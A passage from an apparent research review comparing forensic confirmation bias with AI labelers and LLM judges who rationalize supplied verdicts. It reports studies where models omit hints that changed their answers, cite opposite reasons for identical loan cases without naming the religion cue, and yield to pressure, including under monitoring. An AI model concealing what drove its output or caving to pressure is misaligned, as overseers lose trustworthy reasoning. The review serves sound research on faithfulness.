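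A plausible explanation is that signatures vary naturally, and an examiner who has studied six genuine ones knows how much variation to expect in the seventh. This is the same reasoning as the answer-key argument, and the result is some evidence for it. A gap of nearly 14 points is hard to dismiss, even though the study has limits. Merlino and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions were artificial. Examiners worked from a screen without their usual tools, had to choose an answer, and sometimes had less material than they would accept in casework. The report also has no breakdown showing whether seeing the known signatures first made examiners too ready to call a forgery genuine.

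The experiment challenges the assumption that people should always study the work before they see a reference. For an overseer's training data, it suggests that giving the author a worked solution early may improve the verdict, even if it also affects how the author reads an ambiguous step. A developer would have to measure both effects. The finding does not support giving the author the verdict, because no one told the examiners which answer was correct. They saw known signatures, which are reference material, and understanding those is half the difficulty of the task.

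### Wells, Ostrum and the burden of proof

Most of this research came after Krane and colleagues proposed sequential unmasking in 2008. Jeffrey Wells, a biologist at West Virginia University, agreed that a suspect's profile should not influence how an examiner reads a trace, but objected that nobody knew how often it did. He wrote that without that figure, laboratories could adopt the reform without ever learning whether it had helped.

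This objection is strong, but it can be partly answered. A laboratory that records a reading before and after the analyst sees the suspect's profile can count how often the reading changes. It can't tell from ordinary casework whether the changes were improvements, because it rarely learns the truth. It would need to mix test samples with known answers in with the real ones to find out.

Krane and colleagues replied that people in general tend to see what they expect, and that it would take a leap of faith to assume that DNA analysts are immune. They cited studies of fingerprint, hair and psychological examiners as confirmation. Brent Ostrum, a senior document examiner at the Canada Border Services Agency, then went through those studies one by one and found much less than he had expected:

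- Several had used students. One trained 14 students to compare hairs, and another tested 27 university volunteers on fingerprints.
- The two 2006 fingerprint experiments with working examiners were tiny, and most of the changes they found were away from identification, which is the less alarming direction.
- Two of the studies had found no significant bias. One involved 48 forensic science students comparing fingerprints, and the other involved 180 mental health experts assessing insanity pleas.

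Ostrum concluded that the evidence was inconclusive and inconsistent, and that laboratories should wait for better research because a premature change might cause worse problems than the one it was meant to fix.

The reply from Krane and colleagues is uneven, but they were right to correct the description of Miller's participants, and they had a fair answer to Ostrum's observation that examiners shifted mostly away from identification. In one experiment, six fingerprint examiners abandoned 5 of 24 identifications and 1 of 24 exclusions. If the decisions were independent and both kinds were equally easy to overturn, a split at least that lopsided would occur about 19% of the time. The other experiment used only pairs that the experts had previously identified, so it couldn't have detected a shift toward identification. The pattern Ostrum noticed may therefore be due to chance in a small sample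 and to the experiments' design. Krane and colleagues add that the information examiners receive in real cases usually points toward guilt.

Other parts of the reply are weaker. They treat the single switch from exclusion to identification as a false-positive rate of about 2%, but one decision is far too little evidence for a rate. They compare believing that experience cures bias to believing that a painter could overcome color blindness with practice, but this assumes what the experiments were supposed to establish. They also don't address the two studies that found no significant bias, although they had cited both as support.

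Krane and colleagues' best argument is that laboratories should adopt blind procedures without waiting for proof, because these procedures are normal in other sciences and have almost no downside, while a wrongful conviction is a terrible outcome. This is persuasive if the downside really is that small. Ostrum's warning about unforeseen problems looked vague in 2009, as Krane and colleagues said, but the 2020 signature experiment gives it some support. If studying the questioned item first makes some examiners less accurate, the safeguard can introduce errors. Hiding a confession from a document examiner still seems to have almost no downside, so the argument is stronger for withholding case information than for controlling the order in which examiners see the trace and the reference.

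### Three claims that need different evidence

Much of the disagreement comes from conflating three claims: that context can shift an expert's judgment, that it often does so in casework, and that it makes experts less accurate.

Good evidence supports the claim that context can shift judgments. Cooper and Meterko (2019), in *Cognitive bias research in forensic science*, reviewed 29 studies and found only two too flawed to be useful. Twenty-two restricted their analyses to working examiners, trainees or both, which largely answers Ostrum's complaint about students. Nine studies found evidence of effects from information about the suspect or the crime, four from the way examiners received comparison samples, and four from knowledge of an earlier conclusion.

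Curley, Munro and colleagues, in *Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions*, draw on the same review to criticize the studies' small samples, misapplied statistical tests and unexplained assignment of participants to groups. Eleven of the studies concerned fingerprints, and the 13 other fields had only one to three studies each, so the evidence for any one of those fields is thin. Journals may also be more willing to publish an experiment that finds bias than one that doesn't. Even so, the effects are unlikely to all be artifacts, because similar ones have appeared with different methods and different kinds of evidence, mostly where the material was ambiguous.

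The claim that context often shifts judgments in casework has much weaker support. The Mayfield and Laughman cases show that it happens, but a handful of notorious cases can't establish how often. Asking examiners doesn't help much either. Curley and colleagues describe a survey in which forensic experts were more willing to see bias in other fields than in their own, and least willing to see it in themselves.

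The most direct casework figures, by contrast, show little sign of bias. Lewis cites an analysis of fingerprint cases at the Minnesota Bureau of Criminal Apprehension, in which examiners made identifications in 21% of cases with a lot of police contact and background information, and in 22% of cases with none. But cases were not randomly assigned to the two groups, which may have differed in how many suspects were guilty or how clear the prints were. Similar rates could also hide errors in both directions, so the point Wells made about frequency almost two decades ago still stands.

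Whether context lowers accuracy depends on whether the context is true. Miller gave participants a false suspicion, so any shift toward it was an error. Many bias experiments use false context, which is a sensible way to detect influence but can't show the average effect on accuracy. In real investigations, the police usually have some reason for their suspicions. The Open University's *CSI*, an article by Curley and Munro, argues that a suspect's fingerprints are more likely than not to match those from the scene, so context that pushes examiners toward "match" could make them right more often.

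A hypothetical example shows when this would be true. In this example, a blind examiner declares a match for 90% of pairs from the same person and 5% of pairs from different people. After the examiner hears about a confession, those rates rise to 97% and 15%. If 80% of the pairs in casework come from the same person, the confession raises overall accuracy from 91% to about 95%. If only half do, accuracy falls from 92.5% to 91%. Either way, the number of false matches triples, and the likelihood ratio of a declared match drops from 18 to about 6.5.

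This is a numerical example of the criminalist's paradox. A laboratory that measured only the share of correct conclusions could decide that context was helping, even as each reported match became weaker evidence. Curley and Munro accept that using context may be legally inappropriate even where it improves accuracy. Existing experiments support the narrower claim that misleading context causes errors, particularly with ambiguous material. They don't establish that context lowers accuracy on average, and context that is mostly correct may well raise it.

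## Whether human and AI labelers fit their reasons to a supplied verdict

The forensic experiments do not show whether the people and models that label AI data behave as examiners do. Few of the relevant experiments on labelers involve giving reasons for a supplied verdict. Most test something a little different, such as the effect of a false memory of one's own choice or of a label showing who wrote a text, so their relevance depends on how close they come to a supplied verdict.

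### People who defend choices they did not make

In a choice-blindness experiment, a participant picks one of two options, and the experimenter secretly swaps them and asks the participant to explain the choice as if it were their own. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes the best-known version, which used photographs of faces. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and gave detailed, confident reasons for preferring faces they had rejected. When researchers reversed people's answers to moral and political questions, participants noticed a third to a half of the changes.

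Wu adapted the method to AI preference data. Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the response they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and the workers had to justify the choice. They pointed out the swap in 18 of 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 workers never did. Wu then sorted the justifications by what they referred to.

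| What the justification referred to | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| The swap itself | 9% |
| The response the participant had really chosen | 34.5% |
| The response shown in its place | 21% |
| Nothing specific to either | 35.5% |

The main result is that participants did not object to 91% of the swaps, but the 21% figure is a better measure of rationalization. One participant had chosen an answer explaining how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. The page then swapped in the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

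The 34.5% is more encouraging because these participants gave reasons that fit a response no longer on the screen, even though they didn't object to the swap. They had read both responses before they saw the false verdict, and they seem to have still remembered what they read. Language models did most of the sorting, with some manual checking, so the exact shares are uncertain.

Participants also believed that the verdict was their own, whereas a labeler usually knows that someone else supplied it. Many participants may also have cared little about their original choice, since they agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that annotators often have no settled preference and construct one on the spot from available cues. In its analysis, removing the most inconsistent annotators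 changed the majority judgment of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. If this is typical, labelers who are given a verdict often have only a weak view of their own, or none, that could conflict with it.

Having to give reasons can also improve judgment, depending on when people learn that they must give them. The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed research on this in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). People think more self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. If they learn this only after committing to an opinion, they tend to defend it. If they know what the audience thinks, they tend to shift their own views toward the audience's.

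An author who hasn't seen the label and expects a careful reviewer is better placed to weigh the evidence. An author who has seen it knows what the audience thinks and which side to take, so asking for more thorough reasons may just produce a more thorough defense of the label.

### Annotators who see an AI's label first

Human labelers increasingly start from a model's suggestion. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) report a preregistered experiment in which 410 crowdworkers tagged excerpts from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy, with five people tagging each excerpt. Among annotators who saw no suggestions, a majority of the five applied 40% of the tags that GPT-4 had picked. Among those who saw GPT-4's tags first, a majority applied between 81% and 87% of them, depending on how the interface displayed the tags.

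Annotators who saw suggestions didn't work faster, and they failed simple comprehension checks no more often than those who didn't see them. On the main dataset, they also felt more confident in their answers. So they weren't obviously careless, which fits the forensic finding that this kind of influence doesn't feel like bias. Some of the extra tags may have been correct ones that people had overlooked, but because the task is subjective, the experiment can't show how many.

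It does show a circular effect. GPT-4 scored 0.47 out of 1 against the unassisted majority's tags, and 0.79 against the tags of people who had seen its suggestions. The number of excerpts tagged with one theme, that people base vaccine decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19. An analyst who didn't know about the suggestions would conclude that the model was good at the task and that the theme was fairly common.

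These annotators gave labels without reasons, so the experiment shows that people adopt a suggested verdict, but it doesn't show how they would have justified it. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on guessing speakers' attributes from text, took the precaution of showing annotators the model's output only after they had recorded their own judgments. In several cases the output still revealed a clue that people had missed, such as an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which suggested that the speaker was vegetarian.

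### Labels that should not have mattered

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) made the most direct attempt to measure rationalization in AI judges. They built a set of 1,000 summaries of documents on business, literature, mathematics, science and technology. Five open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, compared the summaries in pairs, chose the better one or declared a tie, and explained the decision.

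The texts stayed the same while the researchers changed the labels showing where each summary came from, either a language model or older software that extracts sentences from the document. There were five conditions:

- **Blind:** no labels.
- **True:** the correct labels.
- **Flipped:** the two labels swapped.
- **Placebo:** an official-looking badge that carried no information.
- **Reveal-after:** flipped labels first, then the true ones once the judge had decided.

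Tapwal and colleagues call a judge cue-invariant if the labels make no difference. In the notation used here, with $C$ for the labels and $\phi(R)$ for any measurable feature of the rationale, that means

$$P(\hat V \mid X, C) = P(\hat V \mid X) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}[\phi(R) \mid X, C] = \mathbb{E}[\phi(R) \mid X]$$

The second condition is close to the requirement that a rationale's findings stay the same when only the supplied verdict changes. But $C$ here indicates who wrote a summary. A judge might infer from this which summary is better, so the experiment tests at most a hint about the verdict rather than a supplied verdict.

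The researchers also compared three ways of judging. An ordinary judge gave a verdict and a few sentences of explanation. A second judge considered accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. Under the third method, Proof-Before-Preference, the judge first wrote notes on each of those criteria, quoting supporting passages but giving no verdict. It could no longer change the notes when it then scored both summaries from them alone and added up the scores.

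In the reveal-after condition, ordinary judges changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases, depending on the model, once they saw the true labels. Judges with locked notes did so in 5% to 22%. The criteria alone gave almost no protection, with changes in 76% to 82% of cases.

### What the reversals measure

The rest of the data makes it hard to tell whether those numbers support recording the evidence first. Language models' summaries were so much better than the older software's that judges preferred them nearly every time. To remove this difference in quality, Tapwal and colleagues used two summaries by the same language model in most of their runs. One of the two "true" labels in those runs was therefore false, and flipping the labels only moved the false one to the other summary.

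If judges simply favored whichever summary had the language-model label, they should have chosen summary 1 more often under the "true" labels and summary 2 more often under the flipped ones. The table shows how many times out of 1,000 an ordinary judge chose summary 1.

| Judge | Blind | "True" | Flipped | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
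| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

Both the true and the flipped labels pushed every judge toward summary 1. The presence of labels clearly affected the verdicts, but their content seems to have mattered much less. Tapwal and colleagues' summary measure shows ordinary judges following the true labels completely and the flipped ones hardly at all, which simple anchoring on the label does not predict. Their separate breakdown of the shifts doesn't settle the matter, because for flipped labels it shows Mistral-7B moving 25 points toward summary 2, while these counts show it moving 45 points toward summary 1.

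The counts also seem inconsistent with the reversals. Mistral-7B chose summary 1 every time, whether it saw the flipped labels or the true ones from the start. Yet in the reveal-after condition, when the true labels replaced the flipped ones, it changed its verdict in 76% of cases. The true labels alone can't explain these changes. A likelier explanation is that the judge responded to the correction as a request to change its answer. Asking for a second verdict without revealing anything would have tested this, but the study had no such control condition.

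The low reversal rate for judges with locked notes is hard to interpret because they declared a tie in 82% to 94% of blind comparisons, so they seldom had a preference to reverse. Ties were usually the right answer, as two human annotators called 94 and 92 of 100 sampled pairs ties. Ordinary judges never declared a tie in 20,000 decisions, although their prompt allowed it. So the locked notes made the judges much better at recognizing equal summaries, and the reveal seldom turned those ties into preferences. It is still unknown whether locking would protect a judge on pairs with a real difference.

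The study's findings about the explanations are weaker. Tapwal and colleagues report that explanations written with labels differed from blind ones by about 0.75 to 0.81 where the verdict stayed the same. They define this distance as $(1 - \cos)/2$, where $\cos$ measures the similarity of two texts and runs from −1 to 1. A distance of 0.75 would need a similarity of −0.5, which is implausible for two paragraphs comparing the same summaries, so the reported distances probably measure something else.

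They also scored each explanation 1 if its wording was closer to a description of the side the label favored, and 0 if it was closer to a description of the other side. Mistral-7B averaged about 0.43, Llama-3.1-8B 0.25 to 0.35, and the other three models 0.10 or less. There is no score for the blind explanations, so we can't tell whether the labels raised any of these averages.

Tapwal and colleagues acknowledge that they give no confidence intervals. With 1,000 comparisons per cell, the reversal rates would have a sampling error of only about three percentage points either way, so the questions about the design matter more.

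The result on padding holds up better. When the researchers added redundant text to one summary, the share of verdicts favoring it rose by 4 to 11 points for ordinary judges, 9 to 14 for judges with criteria, and at most 2 for judges with locked notes. Criteria without fixed evidence seem to have given the judges more ways to defend the longer text. The many ties probably explain some of the locked judges' stability here too.

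Unlike sequential unmasking, locking also lets the judge see the labels while writing its notes, at least in the published prompt. The method only has the judge record evidence before stating a preference. If the benefit is real, it comes from this order of work, and a version that also withheld the labels might do better.

### Cues closer to a verdict

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used a cue much more like a supplied verdict. They told small Qwen judges that 90% of people preferred one of the answers. The 4-billion-parameter model kept its original verdict 86.6% of the time when it answered directly and 91.8% when it reasoned first. Reasoning first also helped against other distractions. The researchers didn't examine what the judges wrote.

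Wu also ran a version of the choice blindness experiment on 15 models. Each model compared two responses and explained its preference. The experimenter then told the model it had preferred the other response and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted this false claim in at most 1.5% of cases. The other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases, mostly when their first preference was weak. People in the crowdworker experiment accepted such claims far more often, but the models had the advantage that their first answer was still in the conversation.

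Removing the reasons from that first answer, leaving only the choice, made four of the 15 models significantly more likely to accept the false claim. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six others still rejected the claim almost every time, and one became less likely to accept it. A written record of the evidence therefore protects some models against a later false verdict, though Wu's summary overstates how general the effect is.

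Models gave in to pressure much more often than to misinformation. When the experimenter correctly stated the model's choice but said the other response was much better and asked the model to reconsider, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time. A hinted prompt, in which a model is told which answer is better and asked for reasons, resembles this condition more than the calm one. The result also supports the suspicion that Tapwal and colleagues' judges were responding to the correction itself.

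Yet models sometimes do not follow the answer they are given. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) instructed 13 model judges to mark answers against an answer key and to follow the key regardless. Some of the keys had been replaced with wrong answers. On a set of science questions with randomly chosen wrong keys, GPT-4o's accuracy at marking by the key fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, mainly because judges rejected answers that matched the false key. The drop almost disappeared when the false key matched the judge's own answer.

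This is good evidence against the idea that a model will argue for anything. A model may reject a wrong label on a well-known fact, but it lacks the knowledge to do so on a question it can't answer, and those are the questions for which developers most want hints. Newer models may also be less likely to reject wrong labels. GPT-5 followed the false keys at a rate of 95.3% on the same questions. This tendency to follow the key makes it a better grader when the key is right, but also makes it more likely to repeat the key's errors. All of this concerns worked answers, though, and a model might treat a bare preference label differently.

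### Whether models admit to using a hint

A rationale that openly relied on the label would be easy to spot. To test whether models disclose this kind of reliance, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question and, when the hint changes the model's answer, check whether the written reasoning mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions with six types of hint, including a user's suggested answer and information hidden in metadata. The models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of the cases where it had changed their answer. Earlier tests found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

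These rates depend heavily on how researchers count. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the model's private reasoning but 28.6% of the text it presented as its answer. Developers who keep only the final text as a training rationale would therefore lose most of the acknowledgments.

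Young cites a result from Cornish and Rogers that is even closer to hinted sampling. On 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Most labels in a training set are helpful hints, so if other models behave the same way, they will rarely acknowledge the label.

Where a hint appears also affects how often models mention it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 models evidence of a user's views, such as political leanings, and checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to those views. All 15 recorded it less often when the same text came from a software tool than when it was in the user's message, and less often when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes. Telling the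 models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably make them record it more often. A labeling agent that finds the verdict in a data file may thus be less likely to mention it than one that gets it in the prompt.

Whether a rationale discloses a hint bears on its faithfulness, not on whether it tracks the evidence. But the hint studies do show that a rationale's failure to mention a hint is poor evidence that it was written blind. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) suggests a possible reason for the omissions, citing earlier findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. A model that already has the verdict doesn't need reasoning to reach it.

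### The same evidence with opposite reasons

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) give the clearest example of reasons changing while the facts stay the same. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 to decide on 2,500 loan applications, with and without a sentence about the applicant's religion. In one pair with identical finances, the model rejected one application, citing its debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, saying the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither response cited religion as a reason.

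Overall, approvals were 3.7 percentage points higher for applicants from minority religions, so the sentence seldom changed the decision. When it did, only 12.4% of responses gave religion as a factor. Either treatment of the debt ratio would look reasonable on its own, so a loan officer would have to compare the two to see the problem.

Judge models also write fluent arguments for wrong verdicts that they reached without any hint. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, when a judge was wrong, human readers could infer its verdict from 87% of its rationales and the correct verdict from only 2%. Most of the rest were unclear. Con-J's vague rationales were a sign that its verdict might be wrong, but these judges' rationales seldom contained such a sign.

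Reversing the evidence can test for the opposite failure, in which the verdict does not change when the evidence does. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) took medical conversations, each with a criterion that a good answer should meet. A model wrote one answer that met the criterion and one that broke it, and Qwen2.5-7B judged each separately. The judge passed the good answer and failed the bad one in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. It gave both answers the same verdict in 44.4%, and in the remaining 17.8% it failed the good answer and passed the bad one.

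According to the counts, the judge passed about 59% of the answers meant to satisfy the criterion and 40% of those meant to violate it, so the likelihood ratio of a pass is only about 1.5. The expected pattern appeared in 37.7% of pairs, which is better, but not much better, than the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each answer. Although the researchers inspected the generated answers, some may not have satisfied or violated the criterion as intended.

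The judge did worse when the criterion was reversed and the answer was left unchanged. Its verdict changed as expected in 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. It gave the first model's answers a failing verdict under both the criterion and its opposite 82.4% of the time.

The researchers tested one small judge, gave it no verdict, and scored its decisions but not its reasons. The 37.7% figure can't be read as a rate of rationalization, because a judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones would produce the same pattern. Still, if a judge passes an answer whichever way the evidence points, its reasons can't both follow the evidence and support its verdict. Anyone testing rationales written after a hint would need to know how well the labeler judges without one before attributing its reasons to the hint.

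### Where the comparison with examiners breaks down

Examiners and models are alike in some respects. Both are easiest to sway when the material leaves room for interpretation, and neither can be relied on to report the influence.

The biggest difference between human and AI labelers is that a developer can start a new conversation in which the model hasn't seen the verdict. An examiner who has seen a suspect's print can't forget it, so a laboratory needs a second examiner for a blind reading. Dror, Charlton and Péron had to give experts their own old cases again years later, without telling them, to find out whether context would change their conclusions. A developer can give the same model the same two answers in three separate conversations, with no label, the right label and the wrong label. Forensic researchers can seldom make that comparison.

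Starting a new conversation doesn't remove what the model learned in training. If the dataset was in its training data, the model may remember the label. An agent with access to files may also find the label there. Repeated runs are also less independent than they look. The DNA analysts' disagreement about the Georgia mixture at least showed that the evidence was ambiguous, but copies of one model share the same blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a finding is real.

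Examiners are supposed to ignore a confession, but a model with a hinted prompt has been told to reach the supplied verdict, so some of what looks like bias in the model may be obedience. That could make the problem easier to fix in models. A developer can let the model answer "inconclusive", as specialists in the fingerprint verification study could, whereas Dror doubts that examiners can overcome bias by trying. But more detailed instructions didn't get judges to follow the key reliably in Lee and colleagues' experiment, so a new prompt may not be enough.

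A laboratory can compare its examiners' habits and look for outliers, as Ulery and colleagues suggested. When one model writes all the rationales in a dataset, there are no other writers to compare it with, and the same habit can appear in every rationale.

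## What a model learns from reasons written to fit a verdict

An overseer model that trains on verdict-first rationales learns from authors who could see the verdict, but it later has to judge new material without one. In the earlier notation, its examples are draws from $P(R \mid X, V)$, and it must produce $R$ from $X$ alone. With unlimited examples and perfect imitation, it would end up writing rationales with probability

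$$\pi(R \mid X) = \sum_V P(V \mid X)\, P(R \mid X, V)$$

Here $P(V \mid X)$ is how likely each verdict is, as far as the model can tell from the material.

If the model can do the subtraction in the soldiers problem, it can identify answer 2 as better. It then draws only on the rationales for answer 2, and the mismatch does no harm. But if it can't do the subtraction and has only learned that tidier answers, like answer 2, win 70% of the time, it would write a confident criticism of answer 1 in 70% of its attempts and an equally confident criticism of answer 2 in the rest. The people who wrote its training examples had no doubts, so it never learned to express any. A blind author who found the problem hard might have redone the subtraction or admitted to being unsure, and the model could have learned from that.

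The harm should therefore be greatest on hard items. DeepSeek-GRM's shortcuts are consistent with this, though Con-J's gains from hints suggest that more usable data can outweigh the harm.

### Three measures of dependence on the answer

In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the mismatch in general reasoning, not judging. One model receives a question $Q$ and a finished answer $A$ and writes reasoning $R$ that leads from $Q$ to $A$. A second model then trains on $R$.

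Their simplest measure, lexical anchoring, is the share of the answer's distinctive words that turn up in the reasoning:

$$A_{\text{lex}} = \frac{\sum_w \text{idf}(w)\, \min\big(\text{tf}_R(w), \text{tf}_A(w)\big)}{\sum_w \text{idf}(w)\, \text{tf}_A(w)}$$

The sums leave out common function words and words that appear in the question. $\text{tf}$ counts how often a word occurs in the reasoning or the answer, and $\text{idf}$ gives more weight to words rare across all the answers.

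Trajectory anchoring measures how much the answer helps at each step of the writing. A model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from the text so far, once with the answer in view and once without it. With $H$ for the entropy, or uncertainty, of a prediction, the score is the average difference:

$$A_{\text{traj}} = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_t \Big[ H\big(p(\cdot \mid Q, R_{<t})\big) - H\big(p(\cdot \mid Q, A, R_{<t})\big) \Big]$$

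For example, if four continuations look equally likely without the answer and only two do with it, the uncertainty falls from 2 bits to 1, a difference of 1 bit at that point. Peng and colleagues sampled five points in each text to save computation.

Probabilistic anchoring measures how far the reasoning gives the answer away. If $\ell$ is the average log-probability that a model assigns to each token of the answer, the score is

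$$A_{\text{prob}} = \frac{\ell(A \mid Q, R) - \ell(A \mid Q)}{-\ell(A \mid Q)}$$

with negative values counted as zero. A score of 0.25 means that reading the reasoning removes a quarter of the model's surprise at the answer.

These measures suit long written answers better than verdicts. Lexical anchoring is little use for assessing a judge's rationale because a verdict like "Answer 2 is better" has hardly any distinctive words. Probabilistic anchoring even gives good rationales high anchoring scores, because a good rationale ought to make its verdict clear. If a reader gives answer 2 a 50% chance of being better before reading a rationale and 90% afterwards, the surprise falls from 1 bit to 0.15 and the score is 0.85. Trajectory anchoring transfers best, but it can't distinguish a label that led the author to a real error from one that led them to invent an error, since both make the next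 words easier to predict.

### Asking the writer to hide the answer

An obvious remedy is to show the writer the answer but forbid mentioning it until the end. Peng and colleagues compared this instruction, and a stronger version with threats, against an ordinary prompt and their own method, which plans the reasoning first. The scores below run from 0 to 100, and reasoning that a model wrote without seeing the answer sets the low end of each scale.

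| Instructions to the writer | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect the question to the answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Don't reveal the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| The same, with threats | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Plan an abstract skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Forbidding the model to reveal the answer slightly reduced the overlap in words but increased the step-by-step dependence. Peng and colleagues compare this to the psychologist Daniel Wegner's work on people who try not to think of a white bear. They have to keep checking for the thought, which keeps it in mind. A model that must not reveal an answer may likewise have to keep track of it.

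This explanation is plausible but untested. Peng and colleagues describe its predictions, such as more attention to the answer inside the model, but leave testing them to future work. Another possibility is that deliberately evasive text is harder to predict for a reader who can't see what it is avoiding, which alone would widen the gap.

The evidence for the increase is weaker than the table suggests. With a larger model, Qwen3-8B, trajectory anchoring rose only from 49.6 to 50.8. An earlier measure, based on how uncertainty varies through a text, also seemed to show an increase, but for the plain instruction that increase disappeared when Peng and colleagues recalibrated the scores against blind reasoning. They dropped the measure because it depended too much on length and formatting. They also had two other models rate how answer-driven 500 samples looked. Claude Opus 4.6 rated the reasoning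 slightly more answer-driven when the writer had to hide the answer, and GPT-5.4 rated it slightly less so. There is good evidence that the instruction fails to remove the dependence, but only weak evidence that it makes the dependence worse.

The skeleton method had a larger effect. The writer first lists 6 to 12 abstract steps. Each step has one of eight tags, such as "plan", "inference" or "backtrack", and describes an operation without its result ("calculate the ratio", not "calculate 0.5"). The writer then produces the full reasoning from that list. For the soldiers, the skeleton might consist of steps that favor neither answer: find the length already built, subtract it from the total, divide by the days left and compare the result with each answer.

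Still, the writer sees the answer at both stages, and much of the answer's influence remains. Before rescaling, trajectory anchoring was 31.5 with the ordinary prompt, 22.8 with a skeleton and 2.3 with blind reasoning, so the skeleton removed less than a third of the gap between the ordinary prompt and blind reasoning.

Peng and colleagues also ran a test close to the second one for evidence-tracking, in which only the supplied verdict changes. They kept the question, swapped in a different answer and had the model write the reasoning again. On a scale where 1 means the two texts share no content words, the change was 0.90 with the ordinary prompt and 0.86 with a skeleton, a small improvement. They give no figure for two texts written for the same answer, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the swap.

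### What happened to models trained on the reasoning

Peng and colleagues took 100,000 questions from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, and paired them with polished answers from a strong model. Another model wrote reasoning for each pair with the answer in view. Qwen3-8B scored 70.0% on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, before training on this data and 33.3% afterwards, a drop from about 21 correct problems to 10.

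Peng and colleagues argue that reasoning written with the answer in view is linear and confident and leaves out the exploration that an unfamiliar problem needs. That may well be part of the cause, but the experiment can't show how much. As they acknowledge, the training questions contained nothing like competition mathematics, and fine-tuning on unrelated material often damages a skill. The reasoning also came from an "Instruct" model that doesn't use long reasoning by default, so Qwen3-8B may have learned to think for less time. Most importantly, this comparison didn't include a model trained on reasoning written for the same questions without seeing the answer. That model's performance might have dropped just as much.

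Scores also fell a lot with the other versions. Qwen3-8B scored 35.0% when the writer had to hide the answer and 40.0% with skeletons. It reached 44.2% in the best version, where Peng and colleagues first trained the writer to produce good skeletons. The score of a larger model, Qwen3-32B, fell less, from 73.3% to 56.7% with the ordinary prompt.

Peng and colleagues ran a smaller experiment, on 16,000 questions, that did include blind reasoning. They compared models on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. They ran the experiment twice, with a different model supplying and grading the data each time.

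| Reasoning used for training | Qwen3-Max-Preview | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | 45.2 | 37.8 |
| Blind, best of three attempts | 46.7 | 39.2 |
| Answer visible, ordinary prompt | 44.0 | 35.4 |
| Answer visible, told to hide it | 45.5 | 36.9 |
| Answer visible, skeleton | 48.2 | 39.6 |
| Answer visible, skeleton from a trained writer | 55.1 | 44.0 |

Blind reasoning beat ordinary answer-visible reasoning by only 1.2 and 2.4 points, far less than the sharp drop on AIME. The best results came from a method that shows the writer the answer, although its writer also had extra training. A developer looking only at this table would keep showing the writer the answer and add a skeleton.

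The table also casts doubt on trajectory anchoring as a guide to training data. Telling the writer to hide the answer raised that measure, yet the models trained on the resulting rationales scored higher than those trained on rationales from the ordinary prompt. In the main experiment, the same instruction improved Qwen3-8B's results on three benchmarks by about a point each and lowered its score on a test of long conversations from 38.2 to 35.5. If step-by-step dependence were what made the trained models worse, most of these scores should have fallen.

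The answers in these experiments were full replies to chat requests, and the trained models had to write such replies themselves. An overseer has to find what is wrong with someone else's work. The same kind of mismatch exists there, but the size of any effect could be quite different, so the AIME figures shouldn't be applied to judges.

### A legal test with edited facts

In *JPO*, Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026) train models to predict the applicable law, the charge and the sentence from the facts of a Chinese criminal case. A large teacher model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, is given both the facts and the court's judgment and writes a rationale. A smaller model learns to imitate these rationales without being given the judgment. The researchers then train it with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct predictions, complete reasoning and consistency between its steps.

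In early experiments, the teacher often reasoned backward from the judgment. Kang and colleagues therefore required four steps in a fixed order: extract the facts, match them to the law, determine the charge and work out the sentence. To test whether requiring these steps mattered, they trained a second model on rationales from an unconstrained, answer-first prompt and kept everything else the same.

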